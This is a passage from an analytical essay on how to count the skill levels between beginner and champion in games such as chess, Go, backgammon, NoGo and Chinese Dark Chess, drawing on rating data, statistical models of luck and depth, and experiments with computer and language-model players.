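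The chess entry of 16 players fits a threshold of 70% or 71% rather than 60%. A chain of 16 players has 15 steps, and 2,300 points hold exactly 15 full steps if each is between about 144 and 153 points wide. The entry for Go on a small 9×9 board doesn't fit 60% either. Its range of 2,200 points, measured on computer players, should give 32 players at that threshold, but the table has 14, which fits a threshold of 71% to 73%.

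The chess figure probably kept Bill Robertie's threshold when the definition changed to 60%, which would explain the printed 16. According to the paper, the figure draws on "estimates from Elo scales and Bill Robertie's results", and the reprints of his article use thresholds of 70% or more. The paper applies its own definition correctly elsewhere, for example when it converts a range of 271 points in Chinese Dark Chess, a variant with hidden pieces, into a depth of 3.84.

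The table overstates Go's lead over chess because it counts Go in steps of 60% and chess in larger steps. With steps of 60% for both, the table would show 40 players for Go and 33 for chess, and Go's lead would fall from a factor of 2.5 to about 1.2. The chess entry of 16 is still true because the table says "at least".

### Go and chess at a common threshold

The next table compares the two games on the same basis, using the ordinary Elo formula for chess and the EGF's current formula for Go.

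| Game | Beginner | Champion | Steps at 75% | Steps at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 300 | 2872 | 13.5 | 36.5 |
| Chess | 600 | 2872 | 11.9 | 32.3 |
| Chess | 1000 | 2872 | 9.8 | 26.6 |
| Chess | 1300 | 2872 | 8.2 | 22.3 |
| Go | 30 kyu | 10 dan | 16.8 | 45.6 |
| Go | 20 kyu | 10 dan | 15.1 | 40.9 |
| Go | 30 kyu | 9 dan | 15.0 | 40.6 |
| Go | 20 kyu | 9 dan | 13.2 | 35.9 |

"Go 40, chess 14" is not a fair comparison. Forty steps is a reasonable count for Go at the 60% threshold, and 14 is reasonable for chess at 75% if the beginner is very weak, but no row of the table shows close to 40 steps for Go at 75%. In any fair comparison at either threshold, Go has fewer than twice as many steps as chess.

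How much deeper Go is than chess depends on which beginners are compared. Someone who has just learned the rules is about 30 kyu in Go and perhaps 300 to 600 in chess, which gives Go 16.8 steps and chess 11.9 to 13.5. For players with a little practice, one participant in *Playing other abstract board games?* guessed that a chess rating of 1000 corresponds to 17 or 18 kyu, which gives Go about 14.6 steps and chess 9.8. These pairings make Go between a quarter and a half deeper. Comparing a 30-kyu novice with Mérő's chess player rated 1300 would make Go about twice as deep, but only because the chess player has had much more practice.

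Most of Go's apparent lead in the same discussion came from an old formula that the EGF has since replaced because it did not match the results. One participant first compared the raw ranges, about 3,900 EGF points for Go and 2,560 points for chess. After another objected that the points were not equal, the first converted both ranges to steps of 65%. Chess had about 26 steps. Go had 58, later corrected to 48, or 40 under another assumption about the ends of the scale. The current formula gives Go only 27 steps of this size from 30 kyu to 9 dan, and the Elo formula gives chess 23 between 300 and 2800.

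### How draws shorten the chess range

Part of the remaining difference comes from draws. According to Regan, more than half of top-level chess games are drawn. Go tournaments use rules that make draws impossible. A draw gives each player half a point however well they played, so it pulls both expected scores towards 50%.

If a strong grandmaster wins 55% of games against a weaker one, draws 40% and loses 5%, the expected score is 75%, or one step. But the stronger player wins eleven games for every loss. In Go, where every game has a winner, a player with odds of eleven to one would be more than two steps ahead.

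For two players close in strength, the size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let d be the share of games drawn and q the stronger player's share of the decisive games. The expected score is

E = d/2 + (1 − d) × q.

If q rises by one percentage point, E rises by only 1 − d of a point. When half the games are drawn, ratings based on scores therefore show half the separation that the decisive games alone would show, and when five in six are drawn, they show a sixth of it.

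The 2014 engine final that Regan describes is an extreme case. Only 11 of its 64 games had a winner, and Komodo won by three points, so it had seven wins to Stockfish's four. Komodo's score over all 64 games corresponds to a lead of 16 Elo points, compared with 97 if the draws are left out. Eleven decisive games are too few to measure either program's strength, but they show how much draws can compress a rating difference.

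Among human players, draws compress the scale most at the top, because weaker players draw less often. Berg found that evenly matched players rated at least 2500 draw about half their games. The range from 2500 to Carlsen contains just under two steps, and counting only decisive games would roughly double that, adding about two steps to the chess total. Excluding draws below 2500 would add some more. The count from a beginner rated 600 would then rise from 11.9 to about 14, and the count from 300 would rise to between 15 and 16, compared with 16.8 for Go. These totals ignore other errors in both scales, which are large enough to account for most of the remaining gap.

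Draws also limit how far above the champion any player can be. Regan calculates that if a human rated 2800 can draw one game in 50 against an engine, the engine's rating cannot exceed 3600, because half a point in 50 games means odds of 99 to one. The limit is tighter for programs. He suggests that the best engines of 2014, rated about 3300, might already be able to draw at least one game in five against any opponent. Even a perfect player would then score at most 90% against them, and so be no more than two steps above them.

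## Statistical models fitted to large records of games

Few games have rating lists that reach from beginners to champions, and existing lists use different formulas. Researchers can instead fit the same model to a large record of results for each game and measure how widely the players' strengths vary. This puts chess, tennis, backgammon and poker on one scale. But it measures the spread of skill among the recorded players, not the distance from a beginner to the champion.

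### The spread of fitted Elo ratings

Many countries restrict games of chance but not games of skill, and their courts have no agreed way to tell them apart. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, proposed a test based on players' ratings. The ratings spread out when a game depends on skill, because past results predict future ones, and stay close together when it depends on chance.

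Every player starts with a rating of zero. After each match, the rating changes by k × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the score expected under the Elo formula, and k controls how far one result moves a rating. For each game, Duersch and colleagues chose the k that gave the smallest squared prediction error. This k was 104 for Go, 57 for chess, and about 6 for backgammon and 5 for two-player poker.

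A fixed k would give equally good players different ratings. If every match were a coin flip and k were 32, the ratings would eventually have a standard deviation of about 53 points. When Duersch and colleagues replaced the results in three of their data sets with coin flips and fitted k, the standard deviation was below 0.6 points.

The chess record contains 4.25 million games at standard time limits among about 234,000 players. The Go record has 222,000 games played without handicaps on online-go.com, and the tennis record has 615,000 men's professional matches. The backgammon record comes from a European gaming site where people play for money, and the poker record comes from small online tournaments with an entry fee of $3.50. The main results include only players with at least 25 matches, because a player's rating stays near zero after just a few matches.

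The first three columns of figures below are from the paper. The last two convert its rating ranges into 75% steps.

| Game | Players with 25+ matches | Standard deviation (Elo points) | Expected score of a player one standard deviation better | 1st to 99th percentile, in steps | Weakest to strongest, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 3,165 | 278.9 | 83.3% | 6.8 | 11.0 |
| Tennis | 6,502 | 218.8 | 77.9% | 5.4 | 9.6 |
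| Chess | 71,345 | 171.7 | 72.9% | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| 50%-chess | 71,345 | 44.9 | 56.4% | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Backgammon | 780 | 24.8 | 53.6% | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Poker (two players) | 1,883 | 22.9 | 53.3% | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Go, tennis and chess are much too far ahead of backgammon and poker for the gap to be an accident of the data. A simpler method in the same paper, which predicts each result from the player's average past score, also puts them well ahead.

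The order within the top three is much less certain. Go's spread is 1.6 times that of chess, but the Go data come from a website open to anyone, while the chess data come from recorded games at standard time limits, which few beginners play. Including players with fewer than 25 matches moves tennis slightly ahead of Go, at 143 points to 140, with chess at 124.

Draws account for some of Go's lead. The prediction errors in the paper imply that about 28% of the chess games were drawn. If two players one standard deviation apart draw equally often, the stronger wins about 82% of their decisive games, close to the 83.3% for Go. The true chess figure is probably a little lower, because draws are less common between unequal players.

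These records also provide a check on the expert counts. In Yahtzee, the best and worst of the regular players are 152 points apart, or 2.2 steps at a 60% threshold, enough for a line of three players. Elias, Garfield and Gutschera had guessed two or three. However, the site gives both players the same dice rolls, which removes some of the luck. Backgammon's 1.3 steps are far fewer than Robertie's 8, but he based his count on 25-point matches and started from a complete beginner.

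### Chess with half the results replaced by coin flips

The spread of ratings gives no natural dividing line between skill and chance, so Duersch and colleagues created a benchmark called "50%-chess". They replaced a random half of the chess results with coin flips, kept draws as frequent as in real chess, and fitted the ratings again. They classify any game with a narrower spread than 50%-chess as mainly chance. Backgammon and poker fall below the benchmark, while an online version of Tetris is above it, with a standard deviation of 96 points for two players.

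Replacing half the results with coin flips reduces the standard deviation by almost three quarters, from 172 to 45 points. The coin flips explain part of the drop. A player who scores 72.9% in chess would score about 61% in the mixed game, halfway to 50%, which corresponds to a rating gap of 81 points.

The rest probably comes from the rating procedure. The best k falls from 57 to 12, so ratings move more slowly. Under the update formula, a player who faces correctly rated opponents of similar strength closes about 88% of the gap to their true rating in 25 games when k is 57, but 35% when k is 12. In backgammon, the player closes 19% of the gap in 25 matches.

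The published spreads for games with a lot of luck are probably too narrow. Raising the minimum from 25 matches to 100 increases the standard deviation by 47% in backgammon and 34% in poker, but by only 10% in chess. Some of this increase may reflect who keeps playing, or luck that has built up in the ratings. The order of the games hardly changes, but the ratio of chess's standard deviation to backgammon's falls from about 7 to about 5.

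Duersch and colleagues had to replace about three quarters of chess results with coin flips to make the spread of player ratings as narrow as poker's, so they describe poker as roughly "25%-chess". When they started instead with an artificial game in which the better player always wins, they had to replace about 85% of the results, which makes poker about 15% skill by that standard.

The chess standard also depends on which chess players are in the record. If the record had contained only grandmasters, 50%-chess would have had a narrower spread, and more games would have counted as games of skill.

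### Separate parameters for depth and luck

An ordinary Elo rating can't distinguish a game with few levels of skill from one in which luck sometimes overrides skill. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, use a separate parameter for each. They start with the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Elo model in different units. Each player i has a strength sᵢ, and the chance that i beats j is

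P(i beats j) = α/2 + (1 − α) / (1 + e^(−β(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

The luck parameter, α, is the share of contests decided by a coin flip rather than by skill, so 50%-chess has an α of 0.5. Even an infinitely strong player would lose α/2 of all contests. The depth parameter, β, controls how quickly the chance of winning rises with the difference in strength.

A value of β means nothing until the strengths have a fixed scale, because doubling β and halving every strength leaves all the predictions unchanged. Jerdee and Newman assume that strengths follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1/2. The difference between two randomly chosen players then has a variance of 1, so a typical pair is a distance of 1 apart. ("Typical" here means the root-mean-square difference, which is about a quarter larger than the plain average.)

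Without luck, the log-odds between two players equal β times the difference in their strengths, so for a typical pair they are simply β. If q is the threshold for one level, the number of levels between the pair is

β / ln(q / (1 − q)).

Jerdee and Newman set q to e/(1 + e), or 73.1%, so that the denominator equals 1. One level is therefore one unit of log-odds, or about 174 Elo points, and β is the number of levels between a typical pair of players. Their q is within the 70–75% range that Robertie used. Multiplying β by 0.91 gives the number of levels when a level is defined by a 75% chance of winning.

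### Estimates for games, sports and social hierarchies

Jerdee and Newman fitted the model to 15 sets of records, including some on animal groups, university departments and school students. Among animals, a win is usually an act of aggression or dominance. A department wins when another hires one of its doctoral graduates, and a student wins when someone names them as a friend without being named in return.

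| Competition | Levels between a typical pair (β) | The same with luck set to zero | Levels from best to worst | Luck (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrabble | 0.68 | 0.60 | 2.43 | 0.09 |
| Basketball (NBA) | 1.01 | 0.83 | 3.66 | 0.13 |
| Chess | 1.17 | 1.04 | 4.21 | 0.07 |
| Tennis | 1.44 | 1.34 | 5.88 | 0.04 |
| International football | 1.73 | 1.58 | 4.97 | 0.04 |
| Super Smash Bros. Melee | 1.77 | 1.55 | 5.12 | 0.07 |
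| School friendships | 3.54 | 2.80 | 9.88 | 0.05 |
| Computer science departments | 4.25 | 3.88 | 12.11 | 0.01 |
| Business schools | 4.36 | 4.07 | 11.73 | 0.01 |
| Vervet monkeys | 6.01 | 3.57 | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Dogs | 8.74 | 3.76 | 24.82 | 0.11 |
| Baboons | 13.19 | 9.37 | 39.04 | 0.02 |
| Sparrows | 22.92 | 8.68 | 69.68 | 0.02 |
| Mice | 26.48 | 2.10 | 72.29 | 0.25 |
| Hyenas | 100.58 | 9.83 | 246.42 | 0.02 |

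Each of the games and sports is shallower than any of the social hierarchies. For chess, the estimates imply that the stronger player in a typical pair wins about 74% of decisive games. Duersch and colleagues got a similar result, with a standard deviation of 172 points, which puts a typical pair 243 points apart, or 1.4 levels. The two results should not be expected to match exactly, because the samples and the treatment of draws differ.

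Jerdee and Newman plot the uncertainty as clouds of plausible values rather than error bars. For the games, these clouds are long and thin because several combinations of luck and depth fit about equally well, including combinations with no luck at all. In the 2024 *Science Advances* version, they explain that luck and depth are hard to separate because luck shows up most clearly when a very weak player beats a very strong one, and shallow competitions have few such mismatches.

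Between nearly equal players, the results depend only on the product (1 − α) × β. For chess, this is 0.93 × 1.17, or 1.09, close to the 1.04 estimated by assuming no luck. Assuming no luck lowers β by 7% to 18% across the six games and sports. This range roughly indicates the uncertainty from luck alone, but it is not a margin of error. For some of the smaller data sets, β also depends on the assumptions made before fitting.

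The treatment of luck matters far more for the mice. An α of 0.25 means that even a hopelessly outmatched mouse wins one encounter in eight. A model without luck can fit these upsets only by placing the animals close together. Odds of seven to one correspond to only 1.9 levels, so the estimate falls from 26.5 to 2.1 when luck is set to zero.

The 246 levels between the best and worst hyenas are an estimate from the model, not a count of distinct skill levels. The record covers 29 animals and 1,913 encounters. A range of 246 levels would put neighbours in the ranking nearly 9 levels apart on average, which means odds of several thousand to one in favour of the higher-ranked animal. There are too few encounters to distinguish those odds from millions to one. The data support a strict order with few upsets, but the exact figure depends heavily on the model.

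Jerdee and Newman also tested whether including depth and luck in the model improves predictions. They repeatedly hid 20% of the contests, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the hidden results. The full model did as well as or better than the alternatives on every data set, within the statistical uncertainty. For games and sports, a version with depth but no luck was nearly as good, so most of these results are consistent with skill differences alone.

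### Why a league of equals looks shallow

In these estimates, international football is deeper than basketball, whereas Mérő judged the opposite. The difference is probably due to the choice of teams. The basketball record covers 30 teams in one professional league over eight seasons, while the football record covers about 200 national teams a year, from the strongest in the world to the weakest. Neither includes the school teams that Mérő started from.

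The choice of players can matter, and a small example shows how much. Suppose that human ratings range from 600 to 2800 in chess but span 400 points in a simpler game. Assuming the Elo model and perfectly measured ratings, three leagues of three players each give the following results.

| League | Ratings | Typical gap between two players | Levels between a typical pair | Levels from beginner to champion in the game |
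|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite chess | 2700, 2750, 2800 | 71 points | 0.4 | 12.7 |
| Mixed chess | 600, 1700, 2800 | 1,556 points | 9.0 | 12.7 |
| Simpler game, mixed | 0, 200, 400 | 283 points | 1.6 | 2.3 |

The elite chess league looks only a quarter as deep as the simpler game, although chess has more than five times as many levels. The mixed league, which plays by the same rules, looks 22 times as deep as the elite one. A narrow spread can therefore come from a game with few levels or from players who are close in skill.

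Both teams of researchers recognise that their results depend on which players are in the record. Duersch and colleagues note that if all the chess players in a record were equally skilled, their method would classify chess as a game of chance. Jerdee and Newman call β the "depth of competition" rather than the depth of the game for the same reason. They suspect that games and sports have low values of β because organisers and players prefer contests with an uncertain result. Gilbert and Wells's definition of luck also depends on the players, since they define it as the complement of the variation in effective skill within a population.

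Records of games can leave out much of the range from beginner to world champion, and the chess sample used by Jerdee and Newman covers about a third of it. To keep the calculation manageable, they took only players with at least 200 games on the website Lichess, then a random 5% of those, which left 917 people. The best and worst of these are 4.2 levels apart, or 3.8 steps at 75%, compared with 11.9 steps from a beginner rated 600 to Carlsen. Someone who had just learned the rules would not have played 200 games, and a random 5% sample would probably miss the very best players.

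*Hierarchy and ranking in fencing and tennis* (Asztalos, Balázs and colleagues, 2026) compared results from the two stages of fencing tournaments with those of randomly generated networks. Tournaments begin with pools of five to seven fencers who all fence each other, and 75–85% of the entrants go on to a knockout stage. Differences in ability had a clearer effect in the pools, where the fencers vary more in strength, and upsets were more common in the knockout stage, where the fencers are stronger and more evenly matched.

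Who plays whom can also distort a fitted spread. If strong players met only strong players and weak players only weak ones, the ratings of both groups would stay centred on zero, where they started. The best of the weak players would then have a rating similar to the champion's. According to Duersch and colleagues, some games between the groups are enough to separate their ratings. Their data contain plenty of uneven matches, but how evenly opponents are matched varies by game. Chess opponents were 0.66 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.32 in two-player poker, where people who play for money look for weak opponents.

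The gap between the best and worst players depends on the size of the sample. If strengths follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 100 players are about 5 standard deviations apart on average, and the best and worst of 10,000 are about 7.7 apart. Increasing the sample from 100 to 10,000 would therefore make the game appear more than 50% deeper, even if nobody's skill had changed. Jerdee and Newman avoid this by measuring the gap between a typical pair of players.

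Their choice makes sense for comparing competitions, but it doesn't answer the question that Mérő and Robertie asked. If the record contains no beginners, even a better model can't be used to count the skill levels between beginners and the weakest players in the record.

### Recent records from online platforms

The data that Tang and colleagues used to test the Elo model also allow a rough comparison of games. They include records from online platforms for chess, Go, Scrabble, the video game StarCraft and the digital card game Hearthstone, and match records for professional tennis and the five-in-a-row game renju. Tang and colleagues scored each prediction with a logarithmic penalty, which is 0.693 for a prediction of 50%. A lower average penalty means that the ratings predict the winner better.

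Elo ratings reduced this penalty by 18% in StarCraft, 13% in renju, 10% in tennis, 8% in chess, 7% in Go, 3% in Scrabble and 0.5% in Hearthstone. (These percentages are calculated from the penalties in the paper.) Scrabble is also near the bottom of Jerdee and Newman's table.

Chess and Go score almost the same, although Go had a much wider spread of ratings in the data of Duersch and colleagues. Both results can be right, because online platforms tend to pair players of similar strength, and a game between equals is hard to predict however deep the game is. Draws also worsen the result for chess, because the penalty for a drawn game is at least 0.693 whatever the prediction.

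*Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* (2025) gives ratings from 776 to 1452 for online players of ludo, a dice game in which players race pieces around a board. The middle 80% of players are between 977 and 1216. If the points have the usual Elo value, the full range is 3.5 steps at 75%, nearly three times the range for backgammon in the earlier study. That would be surprising for a game with so much dice rolling. A larger k could explain some of the difference, because lucky and unlucky runs would then push ratings further apart.

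Another way to detect skill is to see whether players improve with experience. *Skill vs. Chance Quantification and Relative Ranking* (Banerjee, Maitra and colleagues, 2024) divided each player's record in two and tested how well earlier results and the number of games played predicted later results. Chess ranked highest, followed by rummy and ludo, with the betting game Teen Patti lowest. Gaming companies own the data for every game except chess, so outsiders can't easily check it. The sample for classical chess was too small for any predictor to be statistically significant, so the analysis had to use a larger group of players.

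A score for improvement can't replace a count of skill levels. Experienced players of a deep game may have stopped improving but still be many levels apart, and players of a shallow game may improve quickly before they run out of things to learn.

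## Experiments with computer players

Researchers can use programs to test how a change of rules affects the number of skill levels in a game. They have the same programs play both versions and set each program's strength by how much it searches before a move. If the gap between the strongest and weakest programs widens, different players can't be the reason. Records of human games can't show the effect of the rules, because different people play each game.

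Researchers can measure the depth of some games only by using programs. Slides from Ludii, a system for playing and analysing traditional games, describe counting distinct skill levels as the standard way to measure depth. One way to count them requires a database of games by known players, but none exists for senet, which Egyptians played more than 5,000 years ago under rules that are now lost. Browne (2021), in *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games*, suggests comparing the win rates of programs of varying strength instead, as one way to judge whether reconstructed rules give a game worth playing.

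### Playing-level complexity

Cauwet and colleagues ran experiments with computer players and introduced a measure called playing-level complexity. It is defined as the Elo difference between a game's strongest player and a naive one, but in practice they use the best and worst players in a given set. Dividing this difference by 70.4 gives the number of steps at a 60% threshold, including any fraction of a step.

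Most of the programs in these experiments use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many games from the current position and concentrates on the moves that have done best so far. More simulations per move usually make a program stronger, so one program can provide players at many skill levels.

### NoGo and Y on larger boards

NoGo uses the board and stones of Go but forbids captures, and the first player with no legal move loses. In Y, the first player to connect all three sides of the board wins. The ranges below assume that whoever moves first knows the best opening. The last two columns are calculated from the ranges in the paper.

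| Game and board | Programs | Simulations per move | Range (Elo points) | Steps at 60% | Average gap between neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoGo 5×5 | 7 | 125 to 8,000, doubling | 186 | 2.6 | 31 |
| NoGo 6×6 | 7 | 125 to 8,000, doubling | 263 | 3.7 | 44 |
| NoGo 7×7 | 4 | 125 to 1,000, doubling | 305 | 4.3 | 102 |
| Y, size 4 | 6 | 1 to 1,024, quadrupling | 885 | 12.6 | 177 |
| Y, size 5 | 7 | 1 to 4,096, quadrupling | 947 | 13.4 | 158 |

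With the same seven programs, the range in NoGo is 41% wider on the 6×6 board than on the 5×5 board. It is wider still on the 7×7 board, even though the strongest program there searches only 8 times as much as the weakest, compared with 64 times on the smaller boards.

The NoGo experiments used 500 games per setting. When the programs chose their own openings, the range was 240 points on the smallest board, 279 on the 6×6 board and 430 on the 7×7 board. If each pair of neighbours played 500 games, the 39-point difference between the two smaller boards has a standard error of about 54 points, so it could easily be chance. The 151-point difference between the 6×6 and 7×7 boards is about three standard errors, so it is much less likely to be chance.

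The evidence from Y is weaker than it looks, even with 20,000 games per setting. Cauwet and colleagues say that the same programs played on both boards, but they describe an extra program, with 4,096 simulations, on the larger board. Neighbouring programs are about 160 points apart, so the extra one could account for the whole 62-point increase, and the average gap between neighbours is smaller on the larger board.

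### How an opening move can hide skill

Cauwet and colleagues also added the pie rule while keeping the board and programs fixed. Under this rule, one player makes the first move and the other decides whether to swap sides. In Y on the size-5 board, the rule widened the range from 947 to 1,186 points, or by 3.4 steps at 60%.

An invented game from the paper shows how this can happen. Black has two possible opening moves, and one of them wins almost every time, whoever plays it. Both players choose it whenever they are Black, so the stronger player scores only 50%. With the pie rule, nobody plays that move, because the opponent would swap sides and win. After the other opening, the stronger player wins every game as Black and half the games as White. Each player chooses sides in half the games, so the stronger player scores 75%, which puts the two players a full step apart instead of zero,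 although neither has improved.

Cauwet and colleagues prove that the pie rule can never separate two players better than the best fixed opening chosen by a referee who knows how both play. With more than two players, one opening may not suit every pair, so the pie rule can do better. In Y on the size-5 board, the pie rule gave a wider range than the best fixed opening, which gave 1,128 points.

### Chinese Dark Chess on a double board

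In Chinese Dark Chess, the pieces start face down, and players turn them over during the game. Cauwet and colleagues combined two of the usual 4×8 boards to make an 8×8 version with two sets of pieces. On each board size, they tested six amounts of search against a fixed opponent that was rated 1000 and used a different search method.

| Simulations per move | Score on 4×8 | Rating on 4×8 | Score on 8×8 | Rating on 8×8 |
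|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 49% | 993 | 28% | 832 |
| 1,000 | 68% | 1131 | 41% | 933 |
| 2,000 | 73% | 1168 | 50% | 1003 |
| 3,000 | 78% | 1220 | 55% | 1035 |
| 5,000 | 79% | 1227 | 62% | 1085 |
| 25,000 | 82% | 1263 | 71% | 1156 |

Cauwet and colleagues report a range of 271 points for the small board and 324 for the large one, or 3.8 and 4.6 steps at a 60% win rate. They conclude that doubling the width makes the game "much deeper", which is strong wording for a gain of 0.8 steps.

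However, draws hide much of the difference. Between 53% and 72% of the games on the large board ended in a draw, compared with 28% to 50% on the small one. With draws excluded, the ranges are roughly 500 points on the small board and 1,200 on the large one. The second figure is especially rough because it relies on a win rate that the paper rounds to 1%. The larger board therefore separates these programs much better than their expected scores suggest. But each rating comes from games against one opponent, so the experiment doesn't show how the six programs would score against each other.

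### Killall Go against Go

Killall Go has the same moves as Go, but Black starts with several extra stones, and White wins by keeping at least one stone alive. Cauwet and colleagues tested 15 versions of the program GNU Go on a 9×9 board, using 50 to 750 simulations per move in increments of 50. The strongest and weakest versions differed by 1,382 Elo points in Killall Go with four extra stones, but only 349 in ordinary Go. If a step is the rating difference that gives the stronger player a 60% chance of winning, Killall Go had about 20 steps and ordinary Go had about 5.

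Most of the Killall Go range comes from a few large jumps. Going from 500 to 550 simulations, a 10% increase, added 417 points, equivalent to a score of 92%. Five of the last ten programs added nothing. Cauwet and colleagues call the result unstable and note that Killall Go's lead over Go shrinks considerably without the biggest gaps. Two versions of another program, with 400 and 500 simulations, were only slightly further apart in Killall Go than in Go.

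The gaps between programs also suggest very short matches, since gaps of 417, 279, 191 and 29 points correspond to 22, 20, 18 and 13 wins out of 24. A score from 24 games has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points. The published range never falls when a program joins the set, so the calculation may have counted a loss to a neighbour with a weaker search as a gap of zero. In that case lucky results would widen the range without unlucky ones narrowing it again, and 15 equally strong programs would appear to span about 400 points. These experiments therefore don't establish that Killall Go is deeper than Go.

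Ordinary 9×9 Go shows most clearly how much the measured range of skill depends on the programs included. The paper's depth table gives it a range of 2,200 points, from a program that moved at random to the best program on a public server where each side had five minutes per game. That is about 31 steps at a 60% win rate, six times as many as the 15 versions of GNU Go covered on a board of the same size.

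### The strategy ladder

The range in skill between the weakest and strongest programs does not show how much computing it takes to get from one to the other. *Depth in Strategic Games* (Lantz, Isaksen and colleagues, 2017) includes that amount of computing in its account of depth. The paper distinguishes a "skill chain", such as a list of Elo ratings, from a "strategy ladder", a ranked series of approximate solutions to a game. Each strategy on the ladder is a complete set of instructions for when to search, how to judge a position and which rules of thumb to use.

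Plotting the ladder gives a curve of playing strength against computing resources, up to perfect play. Resources can mean the number of operations, the working memory or the length of the instructions, and strength can mean the win rate or the quality of the chosen moves. Lantz and colleagues left open what single number, if any, should summarize the curve.

Browne illustrates the idea with three games. The first has a simple winning strategy that players soon find, and the second has only strategies that are too hard to learn. In the third, players see some simple strategies immediately and find more complex ones as they keep playing, and only this game holds their interest. The second and third games could have the same number of steps between the worst and best possible players, although people would make no progress in the second.

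The Chinese Dark Chess results are detailed enough to sketch two such curves. Between 300 and 1,000 simulations, each doubling of search adds about 79 points on the small board and 58 on the large one. Between 5,000 and 25,000, it adds 16 and 30. Extra search therefore loses value sooner on the small board, which comparing only the two boards' total skill ranges would not show. A test with still stronger programs would probably widen the large board's lead.

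Searching more is only one way to reach a higher skill level, and Lantz and colleagues doubt that it makes a game deep. In their view, a game isn't deep if the best available strategy is simple, whether that is a single trick or search alone. They say that games of pure search don't feel deep, don't reward a lifetime of learning and don't allow for multiple skill levels. In a deep game, the positions have enough order that a rule of thumb can replace a great deal of search, so players can improve by acquiring knowledge.

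When programs differ only in how much they search, the number of steps between them measures how well the game rewards search. This could make a game look shallow if search adds little but knowledge adds a lot, or deep if the reverse is true. In Y, search alone separated six programs by more than 12 steps on the smaller board, but people could not improve in the same way, because they cannot imagine a thousand games before each move.

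Lantz and colleagues wanted depth to be a property of the game itself, independent of anyone's psychology. In *Game Complexity vs Strategic Depth*, Stephenson, Perez-Liebana and colleagues (2019) reply that nobody can call one game deeper than another without saying who or what is playing. Some players may be better at long-term planning, others at probabilities or bluffing, and programs differ in similar ways. Stephenson and colleagues propose testing many kinds of program on the same set of games to see whether the curves agree. The experiments on NoGo, Y and Chinese Dark Chess don't do this, because each game's ladder comes from a single search method.

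### Cycles at middling strength

A ladder also requires that players can be ranked in a single order. This is most likely to fail among players of moderate skill, where there can be cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. A perfect player can't be in a cycle, because no opponent can beat it over a pair of games with sides swapped. A player who loses to everyone can't be in one either, because every member of a cycle beats someone. Moderately good players can have many different styles, and a style that beats one may lose to another.

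Researchers have looked for this pattern in games such as noughts and crosses, Go and StarCraft II. They could not test every possible strategy, so for the board games they sampled programs with different amounts of search and different random choices. They then sorted the strategies into layers. The top layer contains the strategies in a mixture that no other strategy in the sample can beat on average. They removed that layer and repeated the process to find each layer below it. A large layer indicates many strategies that beat each other in cycles. The layers were largest at middling strength and shrank towards the top and bottom.

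Cycles can therefore inflate the number of steps in the middle of the skill range. Ten mid-level programs in a cycle, each scoring 60% against the next, would count as nine steps. Counting layers instead of players would avoid this, but the number of layers still depends on which programs are in the sample.

### Language models on newly generated games

The largest recent experiment with a fixed set of players used language models. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) generated 50 betting games, related to poker, that the models were very unlikely to have seen. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches. They played each deal twice, swapping seats, so that neither model benefited from the better position.

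The gap between the best and worst model was 3.3 chips per game over all 50 games and 5.6 on the eight hardest, or 1.7 times as wide. The measure of difficulty was partly circular, because Shadarevian and colleagues fitted it to the models' results. They therefore also chose eight games by how much the best action depends on what happens later in the deal, which they could calculate without the results. The gap on those games was 5.2 chips. Higher stakes explain part of the increase. When adjusted for stakes, the gap was 1.35 times as wide on the hardest games as over all 50.

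Llama 3.3 70B accounts for most of the gap between the best and worst models. It lost 2.56 chips per game relative to the average, while the next-worst model lost 0.55 and the best, GPT-6 Astra, gained 0.72. Without Llama, the gap would be about 1.3 chips.

Cycles were not a serious problem. In 41 of the 47 pairs of models that met, the higher-ranked model did better, and none of the six exceptions was statistically significant. But the chips can't be converted into steps, because a model can win most deals and still lose chips overall. Ranking the models by wins gave a somewhat different order.

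The experiment therefore supports the claim that harder games spread the same players further apart, but it doesn't show that any of the games would have more skill levels for people. In 27 games with known solutions, the leading models got the best possible result against perfect play, while weaker models lost. No humans played, so it is unknown where a beginner would rank.

### Why a range of programs is not a human range

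A ladder of programs does not run from human beginner to world champion. A program that moves at random is weaker than a person who knows the rules and is trying to win, so some of the 31 steps in 9×9 Go lie below any human beginner, though Cauwet and colleagues don't say how many. They considered the best 9×9 programs comparable to the best human players, so the top of that range was closer to champion strength. In NoGo and Y, neither the weakest nor the strongest program is matched to a human level of play.

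Programs also make different mistakes from people, so limiting a program's search produces a weak player, but not necessarily one that resembles a weak human. Regan's noughts-and-crosses beginner blocks immediate threats, while a weak search program may miss one because it ran too few simulations. In *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025), a version of Stockfish that looked ahead only one move by one side lost quickly to versions that searched much deeper. Strong programs and strong humans play differently too. The same paper finds that tension stays higher in games between programs than in games between humans.

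*Quantifying Skill and Chance* (2025) calculates skill and luck without players, using the game tree (the full set of possible moves and outcomes) rather than the spread of ratings. This may help to compare rules, but it can't give the number of skill levels between beginner and champion because a game tree doesn't include players.

Cauwet and colleagues suggest that a measure relevant to people must be defined using human players or programs that play like them. Browne similarly wants programs for ancient games to be slightly stronger than an average person and to choose moves a person might plausibly make, because superhuman programs that play differently could bias the results. Such programs could represent the lower part of the human range, but measuring the steps from there to the champion would still require strong human players or programs that imitate them.

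## How luck, match length and the choice of players change the count

The number of skill levels isn't fixed, even when only human players are counted. Lengthening the contest adds levels and introducing luck removes them, although the players' skill stays the same. *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth* raises this objection with two invented games that require exactly the same knowledge as chess. In deca-chess, two players play ten games of chess, and whoever wins more of them wins the contest. In coin-chess, they first toss a three-sided coin. One side gives the win to the first player, another to the second, and only on the third do they play chess.

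### Longer contests

Suppose Anna wins 60% of single games against Ben, with no draws. In an 11-game match she needs at least six wins, so her chance of winning the match is

P = Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11 − k) ≈ 0.753,

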